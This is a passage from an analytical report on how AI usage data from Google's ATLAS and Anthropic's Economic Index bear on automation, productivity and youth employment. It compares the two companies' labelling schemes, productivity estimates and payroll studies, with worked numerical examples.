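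Even Anthropic's files contain only totals, so outside researchers can't reread the conversations or sort them with another classifier. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but withholding them leaves the companies whose products may change the job market in control of most of the evidence on how people use those products.

An AI company's interests could distort its results in either direction, since it may want its product to look harmless to regulators and powerful to investors. The more practical concern is that the company chooses which products to include. Iscenko and colleagues write that ATLAS offers no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. This is weak reassurance because the sample leaves out paid API requests and coding agents, where such displacement would be most likely to show. Anthropic classified 77% of its API use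 as automation, compared with about half of its chat use. Iscenko and colleagues say openly that they are leaving business systems and agents for later editions, so there is no reason to suspect concealment.

Yin and Ogut raise a related concern that all such logs are much better evidence of how AI helps the people who use it than of how it replaces people who don't. The Conference Board has warned that the Labor Department's voluntary data-sharing scheme could have a similar bias.

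The companies reply that outsiders couldn't do this research without them. Anthropic argues that its in-house institute for studying AI's effects can use information that only the builders of advanced AI have, and promises to report candidly what it learns. The institute's agenda also commits Anthropic to sharing data and research tools. The economists Diane Coyle and David Autor advised Google on ATLAS and reviewed it. Google also published its classifier's poor accuracy on exact tasks, an unflattering result it could have left out.

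Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outside researchers choose what to study. In spring 2026, three outside groups designed and ran their own studies of Claude use (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*). They came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models (*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). Anthropic believes that no AI company had allowed this before, and it released the combined data. But Anthropic chose the groups, and they worked through its analysis tool, so a flaw in how that tool sorts conversations could affect their findings too.

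## Does the recorded use replace work or assist it?

Few people who use Gemini for work ask it to take over a whole task, according to Google's labels, while Anthropic classifies nearly half of Claude's chat use as automation. The two companies may have different users, but they also define automation differently, so the same request can count as automation in one study and as assistance in the other.

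### How the two schemes label a request

Iscenko and colleagues sort work conversations into five intents, according to the role the user gives Gemini in an O*NET task:

- task automation, in which Gemini carries out the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish;
- partial drafting and generation, in which Gemini produces a substantial draft or component that someone still has to edit heavily, fill with data or fit into something larger;
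- review and refinement, in which Gemini mainly edits or checks what a person has written;
- ideation and strategy, in which Gemini serves as a thinking partner;
- information retrieval and learning, in which the user wants facts or instructions.

Anthropic instead classifies how the user and Claude work together. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the user gives feedback as needed. Anthropic counts both as automation. It counts three other patterns as augmentation: learning (the user wants an explanation), task iteration (the two work on something together) and validation (the user wants feedback on their own work).

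The table applies both schemes to requests that a medical secretary might make. The labels are illustrative.

| What the secretary asks for | Google's label | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
| A letter contesting a rejected claim, which she accepts as it is | Task automation or partial drafting | Directive (automation) |
| An edit of her own e-mail, then a more casual version | Review and refinement | Feedback loop (automation) |
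| An opinion on whether her letter is convincing | Review and refinement | Validation (augmentation) |
| A plan for reducing rejected claims, which she works out with the AI over several messages | Ideation and strategy | Task iteration (augmentation) |
| The meaning of a rejection code | Information retrieval and learning | Learning (augmentation) |

The second request shows the conflict most clearly. Anthropic classes feedback loops as automation, and its example of one is almost identical to this exchange. Under Google's definitions the exchange is assistance, because the secretary wrote the e-mail herself.

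Google's label for the first request depends on which O*NET task its classifier matched to the letter. If the task is writing correspondence, the finished letter completes it, and Gemini has automated the task. If the task is processing insurance claims, the letter is only one part, and the label becomes partial drafting, even though the secretary did the same thing. Google's exact task labels are often wrong, so some of its intent labels probably are too.

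Anthropic's scheme also has an unclear boundary between feedback loops and task iteration. Both can run to many messages. They differ in whether the user corrects Claude's work or shares in it, which a transcript may not show.

### Routine and non-routine tasks in ATLAS

Google also sorts O*NET tasks by type, using Autor and Thompson's method. Routine tasks follow rules that someone could write down, while non-routine cognitive tasks need judgment, problem-solving or creativity.

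| Type of task | Share of O*NET tasks | Share of work interactions | Requests for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 35% | 65% | Under 10% |
| Routine cognitive | About 15% | About 21% | More than a quarter |
| Interpersonal | 22% | About 9% | Few |
| Manual | 28% | About 5% | Few |

(The two shares for routine cognitive tasks come from subtracting the non-routine figures from Google's totals for all cognitive tasks.)

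People therefore use Gemini mostly for the kind of work that older software could not do. In Autor, Levy and Murnane's model of computerisation, such work complements computers, and the low automation share fits that view. But their argument assumed that nobody could write down the rules for non-routine tasks, and a language model can work without written rules. The earlier pattern is therefore weak evidence that people will keep doing this work themselves.

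For manual tasks, such as testing vehicles or making minor computer repairs, users overwhelmingly want information from AI. For interpersonal tasks, such as dealing with employee relations, they want a mix of drafting, ideas and information.

Google does not publish one automation share for all work, but the table allows a rough estimate. If users sought full automation in 30% of routine cognitive conversations and 10% of all others, the total would be about 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because 10% is the upper limit for the largest group. Anthropic's figure for chat in November 2025 was 45%. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two companies define automation.

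Iscenko and colleagues call their intent labels a preliminary attempt. They tested their occupation and task labels in several ways but report no accuracy test for intent. They think the contrast between routine and non-routine work may be meaningful. That is plausible, but their method could exaggerate the contrast. Gemini's input includes the O*NET task statement when it labels intent, so a statement that describes simple, rule-bound work may itself lead Gemini to choose automation.

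Labelling whole clusters can also hide automation. In a cluster of 27 conversations, eight users might ask for a finished letter and 19 for a rough draft. Google would label all 27 as partial drafting. If every cluster had this mix, the published automation share would be zero, although about 30% of users had asked for the whole task. Labelling by cluster will tend to understate automation where it is the less common intent, and could overstate it in clusters where most users want it.

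### Anthropic's split over time

In the first Claude study, Handa and colleagues classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Anthropic's later series gives slightly lower figures for the same period, probably because its total includes conversations that fit neither category.

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
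| Claude.ai, January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| Claude.ai, August 2025 | About 47% | About 49% | 39% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| API, November 2025 | Up to a quarter | About three-quarters | 64% |

The share of directive conversations rose by 12 percentage points between January and August 2025, but the share of all automation rose by only about 8, so feedback loops must have become less common. Some users who already handed tasks to Claude may have needed fewer corrections as the model improved.

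The 4-point fall in automation after August is harder to interpret. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But Anthropic also switched to a newer Claude model for the classification, which could account for some of the fall, since it had found earlier that such a switch can change the results modestly. Anthropic concludes that the underlying trend is still towards automation, but three readings within a year are weak evidence of one.

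The split also depends on who uses the product. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, the automated share of women's sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. Anthropic has also found more automated use in poorer countries, even after adjusting for differences in tasks. New users could therefore change the split even if no one changes how they work.

Anthropic sees each API request and its answer without any link to earlier messages. If a programmer and Claude exchange ten messages through another company's software, Anthropic may see ten separate instructions, each of which looks directive. Some of the gap between chat and the API therefore comes from this missing context. Much of the gap is probably real, though, since companies often use the API to run the same operation thousands of times without a person present.

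### Delegation to agents

Automation is different from autonomy, so Anthropic rates autonomy separately, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated because the user hands over the whole job, but it leaves Claude few decisions to make. Building a website from a short description involves many more decisions.

The main text of Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index does not update the overall automation split, but it does compare autonomy across products. Claude Code had more autonomy than chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output. The gap averaged 0.37 points and was 0.53 for scripts and code snippets.

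About a third of the average gap exists because people use Claude Code to produce different things. The rest exists because people delegate more of the same kind of work to it. Blog posts, for example, typically took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code.

Claude Code sessions also use Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Among sessions that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. This is good evidence that the product matters as well as the model. It doesn't show that switching to Claude Code makes a given person delegate more, because people who like to delegate may be more likely to choose it.

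If delegated work moves from chat to agents, a tracker that covers only chat can show automation falling while it rises overall. For example, if 30 of 100 chat conversations are about coding, and 60% of those and 40% of the rest are automated, the overall automated share is 46%. If half the coding conversations then move to an agent, the share among the remaining 85 falls to about 44%, even though users now delegate more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes such a shift in early 2026, with Claude Code making up a growing part of API traffic. This shift probably does not explain the earlier fall in automation in late 2025, which Anthropic found across many occupations.

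Counting sessions also gives too little weight to long ones. If 90 chats each replace ten minutes of human work and ten agent sessions each replace five hours, the agents account for 10% of the sessions but 77% of the work replaced. ATLAS's figures of 10% and "more than a quarter" both exclude sessions with Google's coding agents, because ATLAS has no data on them.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees personally directed worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An agent-hour is not equivalent to a human hour, because one person can run many agents at once and some of their output may be useless. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so many now spend time building tools to monitor the agents instead. Neither labelling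 scheme has a category for this kind of work, in which a person supervises a process without taking part in each task.

### Does assistance protect jobs?

Iscenko and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of AI use at work so far is collaborative. Even if every label behind that conclusion is correct, the labels don't show that AI is displacing few workers.

The records show what a user requested, not what the user did with the answer. A secretary may ask for a rough draft and send it unchanged, or ask for a finished letter and then rewrite it.

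Assistance can also reduce the number of workers an employer needs. Suppose a clinic's eight secretaries spend half their time on letters, and checking and editing AI drafts instead halves that time. The clinic then needs only six secretaries unless it finds more work for them, but every conversation in the log would still count as partial drafting.

AI may assist one worker while putting another's job at risk. If a doctor uses Gemini to write the letters to insurers that a secretary used to write, the log will include the doctor's use of AI but not the secretary's lost work. Iscenko and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which senior workers get more out of AI and firms respond by hiring fewer beginners.

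Anthropic offers a better argument for the optimistic reading. In conversations about tasks in well-paid occupations, Claude produces 1.34 times as much per turn as in those about tasks in low-paid ones, but users also take 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic argues that if people stay involved in the most valuable work, AI looks more like a complement to their labour than a replacement for it. This is reasonable evidence that users don't simply hand over difficult work. But it only compares AI conversations with each other, so it doesn't show whether AI saves labour. That depends on how long the same work took before, and a user who sends 15 messages may still finish in a fraction of that time.

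Evidence from employers also suggests that companies can use AI to assist their staff and still hire fewer people. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. At Anthropic itself, junior positions fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the company's study of its own workforce. About a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said using AI had led them to hire fewer people. The company tripled in size over the past year, so the drop in the junior share was a change in whom it hired rather than a cut in jobs. An AI developer is also an unusual employer, and a fast-growing company may have other reasons to want experienced staff.

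Automating a task does not necessarily mean job loss either, because someone still has to do the job's other tasks and, as Iscenko and colleagues note, coordinate the work.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automation on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. Some tasks require expertise that few people have, while others are supporting work that many people could do. If automation removes the supporting work, the remaining work is more specialised. Pay rises because fewer people can do the job, but employment falls. If automation removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls and employment can grow.

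For example, a group of clinics employs 50 secretaries for 40 hours a week each. Half of their 2,000 weekly hours go to simple filing, worth $18 an hour, and half to disputes with insurers, which take training and are worth $30 an hour. If pay reflects this mix, each secretary earns $24 an hour.

If AI takes over the filing, the clinics need 1,000 hours of dispute work. That work pays $30 an hour, 25% more than before, but there is only enough of it for 25 secretaries. If AI takes over the disputes instead, the remaining filing pays $18 an hour, 25% less than before, and almost anyone can apply. The clinics would again need only 25 people at first. Employment would exceed the original 50 only if cheaper labour led the clinics to order more than twice as much filing. The employment gain in Autor and Thompson's second case therefore depends on demand growing enough, which is easier to imagine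 for some services than for filing.

Under this argument, we can't tell much about workers' prospects from the share of use that counts as automation until we know which tasks it affects. Google tries to find out by scoring the expertise of each O*NET task from the words in its description. It uses an index of how common each word is and how widely it appears across subjects, averages the index over the description and subtracts the result from 100, so a task described in rare, specialised terms gets a high score. Relative to the number of such tasks in O*NET, Gemini use is highest for cognitive tasks in the lowest quarter of expertise, especially non-routine ones. Examples include rewriting news reports in another language and writing product specifications.

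Even if AI were taking over these tasks, it would be hard to conclude from ATLAS that pay would rise and jobs would fall, as Autor and Thompson's argument might seem to predict. Their argument depends on whether a task requires more or less expertise than the rest of the same job, while Google ranks each task against all other tasks in the economy. Contesting a rejected claim could rank low across the economy and still require more expertise than anything else a medical secretary does. In that case, their argument predicts that automating it would lower her pay.

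The other problem is with the word-based score. Task descriptions made up of common words tend to be generic, and Bick and colleagues argue that classifiers default to generic activities when the user's job is unclear. The high use of "inexpert" tasks may therefore partly result from classifiers assigning ambiguous conversations to them.

Anthropic's estimates point in the other direction. Anthropic finds that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to require more education than tasks in the economy as a whole, so removing them would, on average, leave work that requires less skill. It also compares tasks within occupations, which is closer to what the argument requires. Travel agents would lose complex trip planning and be left with buying tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. If Autor and Thompson are right, travel agents'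 pay would fall and property managers' pay would rise. However, the calculation assumes that people stop doing any task in which Claude appears, and Anthropic labeled about half of its chat conversations as collaborative.

### What evidence would settle the question

Google and Anthropic could easily check whether their definitions explain the gap by each applying both schemes to the same conversations, such as the public ChatGPT conversations that Google already used to test its work classifier. If the automation share stayed near 10% under one scheme and 45% under the other, the definitions would explain most of the gap. Otherwise, differences between the companies' users would matter more.

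To find out whether AI assistance reduces the need for workers, researchers would have to study what happens after the chat. They could ask a sample of users what they did with an answer, how long they spent editing it, and who would have done the task without AI. The last question matters most, because the answers could show that a doctor who uses AI to write letters would otherwise have had a secretary write them.

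The most convincing test would introduce AI at similar workplaces at different times, in random order. Researchers would record output, hours, pay and hiring for everyone at each site, including people who never use AI, and would count work done by agents as well as in chat. Google's labels would be a useful sign that jobs were safe if total hours did not fall at sites where use was mostly collaborative, but a poor guide to displacement if hours or hiring fell there too. Wilmers and colleagues have collected many of the records this test would need, and they found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. However, they studied only one company and had no similar company without AI for comparison.

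The same experiment could test Autor and Thompson's argument if researchers ranked the tasks in each job by how much expertise they required before AI arrived. If the argument is right, pay should rise and employment should fall in occupations that lost their less expert tasks. Where occupations lost their most expert tasks, pay should fall, and employment should grow if demand responds strongly enough.

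## Can use be converted into productivity?

A usage log can show that medical secretaries write letters with AI, but not how much more work their clinics get done as a result. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, economists usually multiply the time AI saves on each task by the economic weight of that task. Published results range from almost no effect to a near doubling of productivity growth.

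### From time saved to output

The usual calculation has three inputs:

productivity gain ≈ time saved per task × affected tasks' share of labour cost × labour's share of output

Suppose AI saves 25% of the time on tasks that make up 20% of labour cost. Firms then need 5% less labour for the same work (0.25 × 0.20). Firms also pay for buildings, machines and software, so with a labour share of 0.6, total costs fall by 3% (0.05 × 0.6).

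That 3% is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. After every firm has adopted AI in this way, output stays 3% higher but gets no further boost. Spread over ten years, the gain adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour, can rise by the full 5% if firms respond by investing more.

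*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) bases this calculation on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up improvements in separate parts of an economy. The simple multiplication works well for small time savings, but when the savings are large, the answer depends much more on what people do with the time they save.

### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) derives time savings from 100,000 chats. Claude estimates how long a competent professional with the right knowledge and tools would need for the work in each transcript. It separately estimates how long the user spent, including typing, reading and reviewing. If an appeal letter would take an hour without AI and a secretary spent 12 minutes on it with Claude, AI saved 80% of the time.

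The average time saving was also about 80%, on tasks that would have taken about 90 minutes without AI. It ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In one extreme case, users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum work that Claude estimated would take a professional 4.5 hours.

Anthropic then weighted each O*NET task by its occupation's share of total wages and by the share of working time it takes up, which Claude also estimated. It treated tasks missing from the sample as unchanged. On this calculation, US labour productivity would rise by 1.8% a year for ten years, equivalent to about 1.1% a year in total factor productivity. Software developers contributed 19% of the gain. The calculation assumes that the whole economy will use AI for these tasks within ten years, and that AI will not improve beyond its 2025 level. Anthropic presents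 it as an exploration of current use, not a forecast.

Anthropic tested how well Claude judges the length of tasks by giving it the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks whose actual duration was known. Claude's estimates ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). On a measure that also reflects the size of the differences, Claude's estimates did clearly worse (0.46 against 0.67).

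Estimates can also rank tasks well and still be far off on average, and Claude tended to overestimate. If it estimated that every task would take twice as long without AI as it really does, a real time saving of 60% would look like 80%, and correcting the error would remove over 40% of the estimated productivity gain. The test also covered only the time without AI. Nobody checked Claude's estimates of how long users spent with AI, and Claude can't see what they do after the chat ends.

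### Failed tasks and bottlenecks

In January 2026, Anthropic revised the estimate using Claude's judgments of whether each conversation succeeded. It also tested what would happen if slow tasks held back the rest of a job. The figures are percentage points of annual labour productivity growth over ten years:

| Version | Based on chat | Based on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
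| Adjusted for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| With bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| With both | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Workers can specialise in tasks AI speeds up | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Anthropic's adjustment for failure multiplies each task's gain by its success rate, which may overstate the gain. Suppose a secretary takes 60 minutes to write a letter by hand or 10 with AI, and AI fails a third of the time. If she discovers each failure only after the 10 minutes, she then has to write the letter herself, and those letters take 70 minutes. Her average is 30 minutes, so AI makes her twice as fast. Anthropic's method would put her at 3.3 times as fast. The method is reasonable if people know in advance which parts of a task AI will get wrong and do those themselves.

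The bottleneck adjustment matters even more. Suppose a secretary spends a fifth of her time on letters and becomes five times as fast at them. She can finish her old workload in 84% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 5), so she could do 19% more of everything. Anthropic's original method gives 38% (5^0.2 = 1.38). It assumes that she still spends a fifth of her time on letters, writes five times as many, and that the extra letters partly make up for doing no more of her other work. But if she writes letters contesting a clinic's rejected claims, there are only so many to write. The bottleneck version gives 19%, the same as counting the hours saved, so 0.7 to 0.9 points is the better starting figure for jobs like hers.

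All these estimates also depend on which tasks they include. Anthropic included only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million. With a minimum of 15, the original method would give about 5 percentage points a year instead of 1.8. Anthropic chose 200 because it reproduced the November result, so the later estimate of 1.8 doesn't independently confirm the November one.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

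Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.06 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, compares the inputs to such estimates and attributes almost all of the difference between them to the time saved per task. Acemoglu took his figure for time saved from two experiments in 2022 and 2023. In one, AI made professional writers about 40% faster, and in the other, call-centre workers resolved 14% more issues per hour. The average of the two is 27%.

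The second cause, also shown in Adhikari's table, is that Acemoglu assumes AI will be cost-effective for only about one in four of the tasks it can do. This cuts the affected share of wages from 18–19% to under 5%. Anthropic applies no such filter because, Adhikari explains, people who already use Claude for a task have evidently decided it is worthwhile. That is a fair argument about those people, but Anthropic's estimate extends the saving to everyone else who does the task.

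Adhikari puts the affected share of wages at 18–20% in both studies, but Anthropic's formula implies a smaller share. It uses the natural logarithm of the speedup, so becoming five times as fast counts as 1.61. Ten years at 1.8% add up to about 18%, and dividing that by 1.61 gives an affected share of about 11%.

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic, original method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labour cost affected | About 4.6% | About 11% (implied) |
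| Time saved on those tasks | 27% | 80% |
| Value used in the formula | 0.27 | 1.61 |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | About 0.6% | About 11% |

The larger share of labour cost makes Anthropic's result about 2.4 times as high, and the larger time saving makes it about six times as high. Together these explain most of the gap, and rounding in the inputs probably explains the rest. The time savings differ only threefold, but the logarithm doubles that difference because it includes the assumption that people will do far more of whatever AI speeds up.

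Acemoglu's 27% estimate is probably too low for many tasks today because it is based on much weaker models. Anthropic's data are also old and predate even Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

### What workers report

With surveys, Claude doesn't have to guess how long people spent. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. Non-users count as saving nothing. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports that American workers saved 2.17% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.41% in late 2024, though the figure barely changed in the latest quarter.

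The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds that 39.2% of workers had used AI for their job in the previous week, and that AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours. If users work average hours, they save about 5.5% of their time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. This is close to the 5.4% found in the first results, from late 2024, so most of the growth seems to come from more people using AI. The comparison is rough because the researchers later changed the order of the questions.

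People save about 2.2 hours for every 6.3 hours they work with AI, so an assisted hour replaces about 1.34 hours of unassisted work. These figures imply a time saving of about 26% per task, almost the same as Acemoglu's 27% and far below Claude's 80%. If Claude's figure held for all assisted work, those 6.3 hours would have saved 25.

However, the survey does not support Acemoglu's overall estimate. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of labour costs after ten years, but workers already report saving 2.17% of their hours. With a labour share of 0.6, the reported savings amount to a productivity gain of about 1.3% compared with having no AI. Since late 2024, this gain has grown by about 0.3 percentage points a year, about five times Acemoglu's rate but less than a third of Anthropic's original rate.

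Other surveys give similar or higher figures. In a Census Bureau survey, about a third of workers who had used AI in the last week said it let them finish tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*). OpenAI puts the saving at companies using AI at scale at 40 to 60 minutes per employee per day, or 3.3 to 5 hours in a five-day week, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Saves Workers Up to an Hour a Day, OpenAI Report Finds*. However, OpenAI sells AI tools, and its figure describes heavy users.

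Employers' support may explain some of the variation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared workplaces in their Danish survey of late 2024. Where employers encouraged AI use, supplied their own chatbot and trained staff, 28% of workers used AI daily, but only 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

All of these answers require people to imagine a week without AI, which is hard to do accurately. The American survey's options run from less than one extra hour to more than four, so workers slowed down by AI cannot report it. Random errors may cancel out, but a general tendency to overrate a helpful tool would inflate the estimates.

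### What executives and industry figures add

Executives perceive much less effect from AI than workers do. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues as evidence that AI is widely adopted but that executives perceive limited effects on employment or revenue productivity (the revenue firms earn for a given amount of labour and other inputs).

Both sets of answers can be right. In a firm of 100 people, a saving of 2.17% of hours equals the time of about two employees, but it would be spread across some 39 people, at a couple of hours a week each. An executive could easily miss it. If competitors made the same savings and everyone cut prices, revenue per worker might not rise at all, even though each worker produced more.

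Some firms report gains. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), firms using AI in the bank's region said it reduced time spent on routine and administrative work and helped them produce more with existing staff. Most were still experimenting with it, so their reports are better evidence that gains are possible than that they are large.

Industry statistics are a more direct check. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports on a St. Louis Fed analysis in which industries with 1 percentage point more time saved had 2.7 points faster productivity growth. The correlation was a modest 0.32. The difference is also suspiciously large, because saving 1% of hours should raise output per hour by only about 1%. Industries that use a lot of AI, such as information services, may have been growing faster for other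 reasons.

### Why saved time may not become output

People tend to use AI for tasks it does well. If AI saves 80% of the time on one letter in four and 20% on the others, the average saving is 35%. An estimate based on a log that contains mostly the first kind would be near 80%, and the formula would apply that figure to every letter in the economy. Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who gets AI. The trials Anthropic cites found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time.

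Some of the work would not have happened without AI. A teacher who gets a new curriculum in 11 minutes might otherwise have reused last year's, in which case AI did not save her 4.5 hours. The new curriculum may still be valuable, but it is probably not worth 4.5 hours of her pay, or she would have written it without AI. Such extra work could be common among heavy users. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of Claude users, 82% reported gains in the scope of their work and 86% reported gains in speed.

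Checking and correcting AI output may also use up the time saved. Claude's estimate includes time for reviewing an answer, but a secretary may find an error in a letter the next day, or a colleague may have to correct it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that some workers had new tasks because of AI, including quality review, compliance and writing policies on its use. About 17% of chatbot users reported new tasks where employers had AI initiatives, and about 8% where they did not. Some workers who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks, and a survey that asks only users about time saved would miss the time those workers spend on them.

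The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) points out that workers who finish sooner without their employer's knowledge may take the time they save as leisure on the job. They would be better off, but output would not rise. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they moved saved time to other job tasks, which suggests that leisure is not its main use. Output still may not have risen, because those tasks could include checking what AI produced.

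Changes in quality could make the estimate too low or too high. A secretary who spends the usual hour on an appeal but uses AI to make it more persuasive saves no time, although the clinic may recover more money. If she sends a quick but weaker letter, the formula counts a large time saving but not the lost payment. In Anthropic's survey, 69% of respondents reported better quality. They were judging their own work, but the figure suggests that measuring only time saved misses some of the benefit.

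### Delayed gains and reorganised work

Optimists reply that the largest gains from a new technology come late. Anthropic argues that electricity and computers transformed productivity more by leading firms to reorganise production than by speeding up old tasks. A clinic that uses AI to write letters contesting rejected insurance claims might instead use it to check every claim before sending it. If insurers then rejected fewer claims, the clinic would have far fewer letters to write. A formula based on time saved per letter would miss most of that gain, and a usage log might even show AI use for letters falling.

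Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls or falls while firms invest in a technology and rises later. Suppose AI saves a clinic's secretaries 100 hours in a month, but they spend 120 hours that month on training and new procedures. The clinic gets less ordinary work done that month, although the procedures may save time for years.

The historical argument is a good reason not to assume that today's small gains are the limit, and better models may also remove some of the bottlenecks. But people can blame any disappointing result on a delay, so that explanation needs a test. If the J-curve is right, firms that trained staff and redesigned work early should eventually become more productive than similar firms that did not.

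The Danish study can't yet test whether adopters produced more, because its data on firms' finances end in 2022. It found no effect on earnings or hours, but output can rise while both stay the same, at least for a while.

### What half an hour a week at home would be worth

Most chatbot use is outside work, where the formula for labour costs does not apply. Iscenko and colleagues estimate that if AI saved Americans an average of 30 minutes a week on household activities, the gain could be worth about $100 billion a year.

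Half an hour a week is 26 hours a year. If all of the roughly 270 million American adults saved that much time, each hour would have to be worth about $14 for the total to reach $100 billion, and $14 is a plausible hourly price for household help. Among adults under 65, 62% use generative AI. If only that share of all adults saved the time, each hour would have to be worth about $23.

The 30 minutes is an assumption, since ATLAS does not measure how long household tasks take with or without AI. Iscenko and colleagues say that whether AI saves people time at home still needs research. The total is proportional to the time saved, so saving 10 minutes a week would be worth about $33 billion and saving an hour about $200 billion. If AI saved no time, the estimate would be zero regardless of how many conversations people had.

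The usage data suggest where savings might occur. The share of the sample devoted to government services and civic obligations is almost 20 times the share of time people spend on them. Nearly half of conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters take place outside nine-to-five hours, when many offices are closed. Someone who gets a clear answer about a form at 10 p.m. may avoid a long phone call the next day. But heavy use could mean that people ask several times because the answers don't help, or that they ask questions they would otherwise have ignored.

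GDP leaves out unpaid housework, so it would miss most of what households save by using AI for it. If AI helps a parent plan the week's meals in ten minutes instead of forty, the family gains half an hour, but no one sells anything. GDP could even fall. If someone repairs a dishwasher with Gemini's help instead of paying a technician $150, they have a working dishwasher and more money, but spending on repair services is $150 lower. GDP may recover if the household spends that money on something else, but it still won't include the value of the repair.

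Researchers could replace Google's assumption with a measurement by randomly giving some households access to an AI assistant and asking all of them to keep time diaries. The diaries would need to include time spent talking to the AI. The researchers would also have to check that the chores were done equally well, because otherwise a household that did less cleaning would appear to have become more productive.

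## Can AI explain the changes seen in employment?

If AI saves workers time, employers may need fewer of them. Total employment in AI-exposed occupations has not fallen, but young Americans in those occupations have fared much worse since late 2022 than young people in other jobs. Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI caused.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs

In most studies, researchers rank occupations by an AI measure, such as the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compare employment in the high and low groups before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

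Suppose employment in exposed jobs, such as medical secretary, falls from 100,000 to 95,000, while employment in less exposed jobs, such as nursing assistant, rises from 100,000 to 105,000. Employment growth is then 10 percentage points lower in the exposed group. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate because it subtracts one group's change from the other's. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as population growth.

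A researcher who treats the 10 points as AI's effect has to assume that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. That assumption fails if something else, such as higher interest rates, affected exposed jobs more at about the same time. Similar trends before 2022 make the assumption more believable but can't prove it. The AI measure also has to put occupations in the right groups.

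AI must also leave employment in the less exposed group unchanged. If 5,000 people who would have become secretaries became nursing assistants instead, employment would fall by 5% in the exposed group and rise by 5% in the less exposed group. That would account for the whole 10-point gap without anyone being out of work.

### Young workers in the payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) presents the strongest evidence that AI has affected employment. It uses ADP payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It includes only firms present in every month, so firms that join or leave ADP can't distort the trend. It sorts occupations into fifths by their AI exposure score.

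Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. The headline figure of 19% is how far employment in the exposed occupations is below the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110, starting from 100).

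Some of the shortfall may reflect young people taking less exposed jobs. In 2022, 57% of the age group's workers were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, so the decline in those occupations reduced the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset about 4 percentage points of that, so the total fell by only 1.9%.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses, which agrees with the Budget Lab's findings.

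The gap has widened since the study first appeared in August 2025, but comparing the headline figures overstates how quickly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported 13% in its first version and 16% in its November revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), both from a regression that controls for changes affecting a whole firm. By the simpler measure used for the 19% figure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

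The gap comes from hiring, as employers mostly stopped replacing the people who left. Fewer young workers left or lost their jobs than before, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

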